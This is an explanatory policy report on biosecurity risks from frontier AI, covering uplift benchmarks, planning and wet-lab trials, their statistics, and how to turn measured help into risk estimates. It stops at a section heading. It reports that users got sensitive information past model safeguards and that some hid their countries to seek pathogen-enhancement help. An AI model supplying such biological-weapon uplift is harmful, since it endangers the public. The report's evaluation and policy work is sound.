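# Which biosecurity risks from frontier AI can policy address?

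## What the claim says and how to test it

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin used deliberately to cause harm. Biological attacks are rare. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at fewer than a couple of dozen, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. One explanation is that few people have both the wish to kill and the considerable expertise an attack requires.

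Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could supply some of the expertise. They explain biological concepts, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. The same help is useful to both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker, which makes it dual-use. Biological design tools, specialised AI models trained on biological data, raise a related concern because they can propose new proteins or genomes.

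Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A risk is tractable if a feasible policy with acceptable drawbacks can reduce it by a worthwhile amount. The severity of a risk does not determine whether it is tractable.

### The claim and its three rivals

The strongest form of the claim is that some AI-related biological risks are specific enough to legislate about. For these risks, an analyst can name the user, the model and the task, and researchers can measure how much the model helps the user (the "uplift"). Causing harm also involves steps, such as buying synthetic DNA or querying a model on a company's servers, where a law can place a duty on someone identifiable. The claim can hold even if an AI-enabled attack is unlikely and policy cannot address every risk. It would fail if uplift were negligible,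 or if no regulator could reach the important steps.

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) make a version of this claim in *AI and biosecurity*. They argue that voluntary commitments by developers "cannot stand alone" and propose mandatory national rules for advanced biological models. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, likewise asks for clear triggers for action before a crisis. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 already counts help with biological weapons as part of "catastrophic risk". According to Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases suggest that the operator of a hosted model, one that users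 reach only through its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, can spot some suspicious requests, but they do not show how far any of these users could have got.

Sceptics about measurement think the risk is too diffuse, or the evidence too thin, to legislate on. Peppin and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found the research young, often speculative and limited in method, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that neither "AI bio" nor "biorisk" is one thing. Batalis added that with so few past attacks, it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. The 2024 conclusion about the models now looks dated, because Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, find that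 uplift exists, though mainly on digital tasks. Problems with method persisted, however. A participant at a June 2025 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), observed that the research then shaping policy dated from 2024 and used models from 2022.

Another view, held mainly by AI developers, is that the matter should be left to them because they know their models and can change a safeguard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Many academics who build design tools have also chosen voluntary commitments, though some want mandatory rules as well. The weakness of this approach is that commitments vary between developers.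 The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the frameworks do not specify which techniques suit biological risks. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues checked the public documents of twelve leading developers in March 2024 and found specific thresholds from only two, Anthropic and OpenAI (*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

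Batalis and Manheim also hold the remaining rival view, that ordinary biosecurity deserves the effort first. Pathogens and toxins can cause harm without AI, so a rule about models covers only part of the danger, while oversight of laboratories and DNA orders works whether or not the attacker used AI. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, still supports safeguards on models as one tool among several. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues in contrast that current US measures are ill-equipped for AI-enabled threats. Both sides want several layers of defence and differ mostly over which one legislators should prioritise.

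### From intention to harm

Batalis divides the path to a deliberate attack into two phases. In planning and design, someone forms an intention, gathers information and writes a plan, which may include modifying an agent. In physical execution, that person obtains materials, produces the agent, prepares it for use and releases it. If the agent is contagious, the harm keeps growing after release. Real projects constantly return to earlier steps because experiments fail.

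Text advice matters most during planning and troubleshooting. A chatbot saves the user from having to find scattered sources and translate their jargon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models for biological risk, considers this a real difference from searching the web. Advice on logistics could matter too, but researchers know less about it because most evaluations focus on design and production. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Manheim thinks the toll would have been far higher if the group had planned the release properly. That was a chemical attack, but a group could also produce a biological weapon and then fail to release it effectively.

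Design software is used at only one step, and that step is optional. Someone using an existing pathogen or toxin does not need it, and using it currently requires expertise. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction system, and was soon confused. The need for expertise may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects that within a few years AI agents will run such tools for their users and explain the results in plain language.

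The next phase is the wet lab, where people handle biological materials. This work depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites state weapons programmes as evidence that information alone is not enough. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore separates gains in knowledge from gains in practical ability at the bench. Trials so far have found much more evidence of gains in knowledge. DNA synthesis, which turns a digital sequence into a molecule, takes place between the two phases. Chan and colleagues call it a critical control point, meaning a step towards harm at which a few identifiable parties can stop misuse.

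### Six kinds of risk

In *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis asks policymakers to start from defined scenarios because a safeguard that stops one type of attacker may do nothing to stop another. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable distinguished broadly between AI that gives more people existing capabilities and AI that expands what experts can attempt. A finer division is more useful for legislation because a rule would bind different parties in different cases.

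1. Novices using hosted models to make known agents. People with little or no laboratory experience ask a general model how to produce something that already exists. The fear is one of numbers: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that among very many people with such access, one will eventually act.
2. Trained people using hosted models. A biologist already has bench skills and knows what to ask. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can pose precise questions and judge the answers. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about beginners.
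3. Misuse of open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of such a model. No developer sees the requests, and nobody can recall the copies.
4. Design of novel agents by skilled teams. A group with a laboratory uses biological design tools to create or modify an agent. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had taken a new human pathogen from AI design through to experimental validation.
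5. State programmes. Governments have specialists and equipment already, so AI adds proportionally less, though a small improvement in such hands could matter more. States have tended to find biological weapons hard to control and therefore of limited military use. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from another Washington think tank, treats more precise weapons as speculative but warns that they would change those incentives.
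6. Laboratory accidents. AI brings more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories at the margins of safety rules, according to GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*. Nobody here means harm, so checks on a customer's intentions would miss the problem.

The categories overlap. A trained person may prefer an open-weight model, and a state laboratory can have an accident.

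### Why large-scale harm comes first

The narrow approach to these risks, which concentrates on a few of them, goes back to a 2024 paper by Pannu and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They observe that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to the public, but that a few lines of work could start a pandemic through accident or misuse. They argue that testing a model for every misdeed it might assist would be infeasible, and that the resulting restrictions would do too much harm to science and public health preparedness. They therefore want evaluators to ask whether a model could substantially simplify, accelerate or enable work capable of causing a novel pandemic, or comparable damage to animals, plants or the environment.

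Pannu and colleagues prefer to test for capabilities, with thresholds and responses that developers and governments set in advance. They consider "bioweapons planning" the wrong thing to test because the phrase is ambiguous, leaves out accidents, and hardly applies to a model that outputs genetic sequences instead of text. They also don't want tests built around lists of dangerous organisms. Lists draw clear legal lines and still help governments control who holds the organisms, but biotechnologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and a regulator who watches only the list may miss a dangerous new combination.

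The later journal version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues), is more careful in places. It calls exhaustive testing a "significant challenge", where the earlier text called it infeasible. It also explains that transmissible agents come first because the harm from a toxin or a non-contagious pathogen is self-limiting, even if it hurts many people. Pannu and colleagues concede that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common, smaller incidents.

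Pannu and colleagues' top priority would exclude the anthrax attack that killed five Americans in 2001, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. This is a defensible way to ration testing, but it does not justify a government ignoring such agents. A harder problem is deciding how much acceleration is too much, which Pannu and colleagues admit they cannot easily do. Even so, Batalis, from a rival camp, shares their demand for precision, complaining that no comprehensive framework defines which biological outcomes count as concerning, and that without one nobody can rank threats or design safeguards against them.

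### Five tests of tractability

Severity alone does not tell a legislator what to do. Five questions do more to separate the tractable risks from the rest:

1. Can anyone measure the risk, from past incidents or from experiments?
2. Is there a control point?
3. Can a government enforce a rule there? The responsible party has to fall within its jurisdiction, and an inspector has to be able to tell compliance from neglect.
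4. Is the cost to legitimate research acceptable?
5. Does the measure still work if some developers, suppliers or countries do not take part?

A strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another. A cheap measure that also protects against natural outbreaks can be worthwhile even while uplift is uncertain. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable called monitoring and response capacity "no-regret" for this reason. Restricting valuable research requires much firmer evidence of uplift.

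The tests can also be applied outside AI, to controls on explosive precursors, the everyday chemicals from which people can make homemade bombs. Measurement is comparatively easy here because past attacks are on record. The European Commission cites attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green and Lyon between 2015 and 2019, and the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) could rank 28 chemicals partly by their history of use. The report also identified a gap that policy could address. US federal controls covered import, manufacture and bulk transport, but retail sales, especially online, were largely unmonitored. European law does cover retail sales. EUbusiness reports that member states must run a security screening, including a criminal background check, before they license anyone to buy restricted substances.

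Enforcement is weaker online, where sales cross borders and a buyer can spread purchases over several shops. The National Academies committee cited preliminary evidence that European controls had reduced the quantity of precursors on the market and helped authorities investigate suspicious incidents, with some adverse effects on industry and users. Substitution is the hardest problem. When controls in Northern Ireland covered individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and kept causing damage. The committee therefore recommended controlling many chemicals together, and warned that attackers could still turn to commercial explosives, firearms or vehicles.

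Substitution would be less discouraging in biology, because an attacker who gives up a contagious pathogen for a gun is still dangerous but can no longer start a pandemic. Measurement is harder. The couple of dozen attacks in history leave regulators almost nothing to rank, so the evidence has to come from experiments that compare what people can do with and without a model.

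## How to measure the help a model gives

Researchers look for uplift in three settings. The simplest is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In a planning trial, people write a plan or a laboratory protocol and specialists grade it. In a wet-lab trial, people do the work with real cells and equipment. Each setting is more realistic than the one before and takes longer to study. The measured help has been smaller in the more realistic settings. Models have made novices about four times as accurate on test questions and removed some of the fatal errors from biologists' written protocols, but in the one large wet-lab trial they made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the work.

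### Question benchmarks

Most benchmarks compare a model with human experts. A prominent one in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to build. Its questions cover practical problems in virology, and some include images. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Experts average about 22% on the version that Anthropic uses. Anthropic reported a score of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview in its system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model, and 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

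A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. If a model knows less than the experts, it probably can't stand in for them, and until recently developers could use this to help rule out serious risk. METR points out that they no longer can, because models now outscore experts on most of these tests. But a high score doesn't establish danger. It shows that the model can answer questions an expert wrote in an expert's vocabulary, but the test doesn't involve anyone trying to use the answers.

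Scores also depend on the marking. On one long virology task Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.81 of the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped small steps for which the marking scheme gave points, rather than to the newer model knowing less. On another test, which asks models to design DNA, Anthropic found that the automatic marking could pass designs that would not work in a cell and reject some that might, and it plans to drop the test. Test questions can also be tidier than real laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks built on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments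 and ambiguous pictures.

A benchmark can measure actual uplift if people take it, some with models and some without. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of questions and two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks where they could use models and tasks where they had only the internet. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer design and coding problems, usually one each, with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

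Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the figure should be interpreted with care. A ratio doesn't show the starting level, since rises from 5% to 20% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold. Ten people produced all the answers to the written and multiple-choice questions. A few participants came across some of the questions online, where they were publicly available in full. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time.

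Surprisingly, models working alone often did better than novices using the same models. One possible explanation is that the novices hadn't learned to use the models well and would gain even more with practice. Another is that people contribute little on tasks of this kind. If people do best by copying the model's answer, the comparison measures the model's knowledge a second time and doesn't show what a person could do with that knowledge.

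### Planning trials on paper

Planning trials test whether a model helps people plan an attack, which is closer to what an attacker would need. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, covers the first four. In the earliest, small groups of students used chatbots to explore how someone might carry out an attack, but there was no comparison group using only the internet, so the study could not measure uplift. RAND, a US policy research organisation, included such a group in its study of 45 people and found that teams with a model did not write significantly better plans than teams without one. OpenAI found no significant difference from access to GPT-4 in a study of 100 people, half of whom had biology doctorates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not fully report whether it was statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues also noted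 that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies.

Deloitte bought that contractor in April 2024 and later graded a trial for Anthropic. In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven leading developers, with such a trial, though it left out OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 study. Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because of the combined results of its evaluations.

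More recent trials use people with more training. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. It gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a single mistake would make the procedure fail. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Anthropic reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group.

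Models therefore give uplift on paper to trained people as well as novices, but nobody in the trial wrote a protocol that would have worked. The best protocol written with either model still contained two critical failures, and one is enough to make a protocol fail. Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable. The fall from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 is an improvement of about a third, but how much it matters depends on whether the writer could find and fix the rest. A 16-hour trial on paper cannot show this, because the writers never see an experiment fail and revise the protocol in response.

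Results from groups this small are also noisy. In a previous trial, biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group with the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days to complete their 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three. A difference of one failure between two models is therefore weak evidence that one helps more than the other. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the people added little on average. Mythos Preview working alone with software tools averaged 4.0 failures over five runs.

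Comparing a model with the internet alone measures how much difference AI makes. Users already have earlier models when a developer releases another, so the relevant number for the added risk of that release is the gap between the new model and its predecessors, such as that between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic states that it measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. This stable baseline prevents a series of small increases from looking harmless because each is judged separately, but it will overstate the effect of restricting any single model while others remain available.

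Other planning exercises measure a model's help less directly. Anthropic asked ten biologists with Mythos Preview, and later five three-person teams with Claude Mythos 5, to plan a catastrophic attack. Outside experts found critical gaps in every plan. In a harmless exercise with Mythos 5, teams of one biologist and one skilled AI user designed a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams whose biologist was a generalist outscored all three teams that included a plant disease specialist. Anthropic regarded this as its strongest sign that a model might replace rare expertise. When it repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. No team in either exercise worked without a model, so the claim that the teams did in 16 hours what would otherwise take 40 to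 95 working days rests on the graders' estimates.

Graders also disagree. Three chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1. Two rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero, meaning it provided no useful information beyond a textbook or simple web search. A trial that counts physical results avoids this problem.

### Wet-lab trials

In a wet-lab trial, each sample passes or fails. For safety, the trial must use harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents, so its results are relevant only to the extent that working with the stand-in resembles the real task.

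*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that illustrates the difficulties. Ten employees without laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people finished with the model and one without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four out of five with the model and three out of five without it, but the account of individual attempts adds up to only two in the internet group. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which makes the model's effect even harder to isolate.

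The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. Volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that their machines didn't have. The text answers from o1 were better, but their length slowed volunteers down. The Los Alamos team concluded that uplift studies will rarely be big enough for conventional significance tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail where people get stuck and how the model responds.

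*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial large enough to attempt a significance test. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

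The five tasks use harmless materials to imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial, the team registered its main outcome, the share of participants who completed the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

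Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Many specialists had expected the models to give a clear advantage.

The secondary results, however, suggest that models helped. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But attendance could itself depend on how well the work was going, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. People with models also mastered cell culture about six days sooner. When the team divided the work into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on each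 step except finishing the DNA assembly.

Records of how participants used the models help explain the gap between these results and the benchmark scores. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs of cells or equipment are an obvious thing to ask about. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Benchmarks, by contrast, provide well-posed questions and don't depend on a user who can recognise wrong answers.

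The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because someone else had bought the equipment and supplies and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. It was harder in others, because participants could not email anyone, post on a forum or study at home, and they had only eight weeks.

### What the large trial can rule out

Only 5.2% of the people with a model and 6.6% of those without one finished, so the trial was too small to show that models don't help in the laboratory.

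Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The internet group's actual completion rate was about a third of what they had planned for.

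The trial used a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level, which calculates how often chance alone would put at least as many of the successes in the model group as were observed. With five successes in the internet group, the difference is significant only if 13 or more of the 77 people with models succeed. If models really doubled the chance of success, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten people with models would succeed on average, which is too few. Allowing for chance in both groups, the trial would detect a true doubling only about three times in ten. For the trial to reach 80% power, the usual target, the true success rate with models would have to be roughly 22%, more than three times the internet group's rate.

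Hong and colleagues did their own calculation after the trial and got slightly higher figures. The trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (a rise to about 17%). By either calculation, the null result cannot rule out a doubling. Neither can the confidence interval around the main result, which runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

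To get more out of the data, the team pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian statistical model that accounts for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A credible interval is the range in which the true value probably lies, given the data and the model's assumptions. For a typical task of this kind, including ones not in the trial, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned from the start.

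The pooled estimate is still the best summary available for novices and mid-2025 models. If it is right, models raise the success rate on the core tasks from 6.6% to a little under 9%. The data are consistent with anything from a slight drop in success to a doubling. They make a several-fold increase unlikely, though some readers of the benchmark results might have expected one.

A larger trial could narrow the range, but detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part. A smaller trial could instead measure outcomes that more people reach, such as the 22 intermediate steps, on which people with models were consistently ahead. But getting further before failing may not affect anyone's safety unless the person has time to try again.

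### Wrong advice or missing skill

People who doubt that AI matters much here saw the null result as confirming that tacit knowledge is important. If the obstacle is practical skill, improving written advice won't remove it, and it should remain however good the models become.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where people had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA assembly task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them. This step requires only a computer, so models ought to have been good at it.

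Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 29 of those took an approach that could have worked. The researchers looked at what people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 had the wrong pieces of DNA and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The original count instead included all 56 people who had requested the correct materials, although many of them had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. Because only 12 people went on to assemble the DNA, that count suggested that most people had a sound plan and failed at the lab work.

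The success rate is 21% for twelve successes out of 56, and 41% for twelve out of 29. So a good part of what had looked like missing skill was a wrong decision at the computer, often after wrong advice. This also fits the one exception among the 22 steps, finishing the DNA assembly, where people with models fell behind people without them.

The 41% is an upper estimate. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, the people who chose a workable approach may have been more careful, and some of the others would have failed in the lab anyway. If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a workable approach and done as well as those 29, at most roughly 25 would have finished the task, which is twice the actual number but only a third of the group.

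Their other finding, which matters more for policy, is that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and they handle badly written questions better. This removes some of the obstacle even if novices' manual skills don't improve. It doesn't show how much more often novices would now succeed, because nobody has tested the new models with new participants, and people can apply good advice incorrectly. Rodriguez and colleagues expect only that future trials could find greater uplift.

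The tacit-knowledge argument still holds, but in a weaker form. Even people with a workable approach failed more often than not, and they still had to produce a virus afterwards. But under the original argument, every failure counted as a lack of skill, and some of those failures came from errors that developers are steadily fixing. The trial also showed that one supposedly tacit skill is easier to learn than experts believed. More than half the people with no AI help taught themselves to keep human cells alive, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor.

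In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. The large trial only partly supports their argument. Its participants learned basic skills quite well one at a time, but around 95% failed to complete the core sequence, even though other people had set up the laboratory for them.

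Machines could also take over some of the hands-on work. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments. Turner (2026) observes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that such a laboratory reduces the practical skill its users need. But people still built, stocked and repaired the Shanghai laboratory, and its makers did not test whether a novice could use it for dangerous work.

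### Is uplift too hard to measure?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* is the best early statement of the objection that regulators are acting on something nobody can measure. Peppin and colleagues complained mainly that the evidence was thin, since none of the studies comparing a model with the internet had found a clear effect, and that the studies tested only access to information, which is one early step on the path to an attack. They therefore wanted researchers to examine the whole path before policymakers relied on, or required, tests of doubtful validity.

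The first complaint was fair in 2024 but is weaker now. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on questions, and Anthropic found a significant one on written protocols, so the finding of no uplift in information no longer stands. That finding was always weaker than it sounded, and so is the 2026 wet-lab result, because a small study that finds no significant difference has often failed to detect one.

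Hong and colleagues have partly answered the second complaint. They tested physical work with a proper comparison group, registered their main outcome in advance and published their code. But their trial left out obtaining materials and everything after production, and no one could ethically test the whole chain with a real agent. Turner (2026) takes up the same problem for the newer evaluations in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, asking how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

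But an incomplete measurement can still help to show whether a risk is tractable. For one kind of user, one generation of models and one stretch of laboratory work, there is now an estimate with a range around it. METR adds that the trial settled a point on which experts had disagreed widely, namely how well novices do without AI. If a future trial finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points, policymakers will know what it is a gain over. (That is also about the smallest gain which another trial of the same size could reliably detect.)

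The objection is strongest for the people and models that no one has tested. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a wet-lab trial with 2026 models, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues described such studies as still to come. Nor has anyone published a wet-lab trial that compares experienced biologists with and without a model.

### Experts and the pace of releases

The lack of trials with experts is a serious gap if, as Chan and colleagues suggest, trained people gain more than novices do. When people tested Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Trials with novices are therefore a poor way to measure this kind of help. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview felt that it helped most in the fields they knew least. One of them warned Anthropic that experts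 might just be worse at spotting errors in those fields.

Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure. Studying work that could be misused also calls for closer oversight, as METR notes. Two experts with the same job title may differ enormously in what they can do, so a small trial could compare an able group with a less able one. One remedy is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order, and compare each person's two results. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their ten non-scientists, who alternated between working with and without a model.

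Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four frontier models came out while the participants in the large trial were at work. The last session took place in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026 and the reanalysis in November, but a developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The organisers' results page, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials, and calls for sustained funding to repeat it and extend it to people with other levels of skill.

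A shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A benchmark is cheap to run again on the next model, but most new benchmarks now become too easy for models within months. METR proposes a separate programme of trials, perhaps two a year, each testing several models at once. Adding a model costs little once the participants have been recruited. The trials would show which benchmarks predict real performance, and developers could then go on using benchmarks for each release.

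Researchers can also reuse old trials, as SecureBio and RAND did, by checking whether newer models repeat the mistakes in the transcripts. This is quick and needs no laboratory. The original participants can't react to the better advice, though, so researchers can see which obstacles are gone but can only guess at the effect on success.

Trials held every six months would always lag behind the newest models by some months. METR considers this tolerable when the chance of misuse in the meantime is low and the developer can still tighten the safeguards after a worrying result. It also wants developers to build those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since they take months to develop. This approach doesn't work for a model that people have already downloaded, because nobody could withdraw it if a later trial gave a worrying result.

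## How to turn measured help into an estimate of risk

Uplift is how much a model changes the chance of success for someone already trying to cause harm. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how many of them act, and how much damage a successful attack would do. A laboratory trial recruits volunteers, so it can't measure how many people would attempt an attack. Tripling a novice's chance of success adds almost no risk if novices never try, but even slight help can matter a good deal if the people using the model were already close to succeeding.

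Analysts combine these quantities by multiplying them:

*expected harm per year = people with intent × share who try × chance of success × harm per success*

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that merges the first two terms into a number of attempts. For each route to an attack, it calculates the harm with and without AI and counts only the difference as AI's contribution. A model could raise any of the terms, including the share of people who try, since more people may attempt something that looks feasible. Uplift trials measure only one term, the chance of success, and only for part of the work.

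That chance is also a product, of the chances of passing each step, because an attacker has to get through several steps in a row. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a world with a few very capable actors and many weak ones, in which a person's chance of passing each step rises from near zero to near certainty as capability increases. If an attack happened, one of the capable few would probably be behind it, because a disadvantage at each step compounds. With fewer steps, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success most, so help with an easy step adds little. Someone who already passes a step nine times in ten can raise their chance of passing it by only about 11% in relative terms, even with perfect advice.

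### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices and two trained people try to make a weapon in a given year. Each novice has a 0.01% chance of success and each trained person has a 2% chance. On average, the novices would produce 0.01 successes a year (100 × 0.0001) and the trained people, though far fewer, would produce 0.04 (2 × 0.02).

Suppose a new model triples everyone's chance of success. The novices' expected successes rise from 0.01 to 0.03, and the trained pair's rise from 0.04 to 0.12. The two trained people therefore account for 0.08 of the 0.10 added expected successes, or four fifths of the added risk. A trial that tested only novices would correctly measure a threefold uplift but miss most of the increase in risk.

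If the model also leads 300 novices to try instead of 100, each with the tripled chance of success, they produce 0.09 expected successes. The novices then add as much risk as the trained pair.

Removing steps has a larger effect. A novice with a 10% chance at each of four steps has a 0.01% chance overall, and a trained person with about a 38% chance at each step has a 2% chance overall. If new tools made two of the steps unnecessary, the overall chances would rise to 1% for the novice and about 14% for the trained person. The expected number of successes a year would then be 1 for the original 100 novices and 0.28 for the two trained people.

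### An estimate for lone attackers

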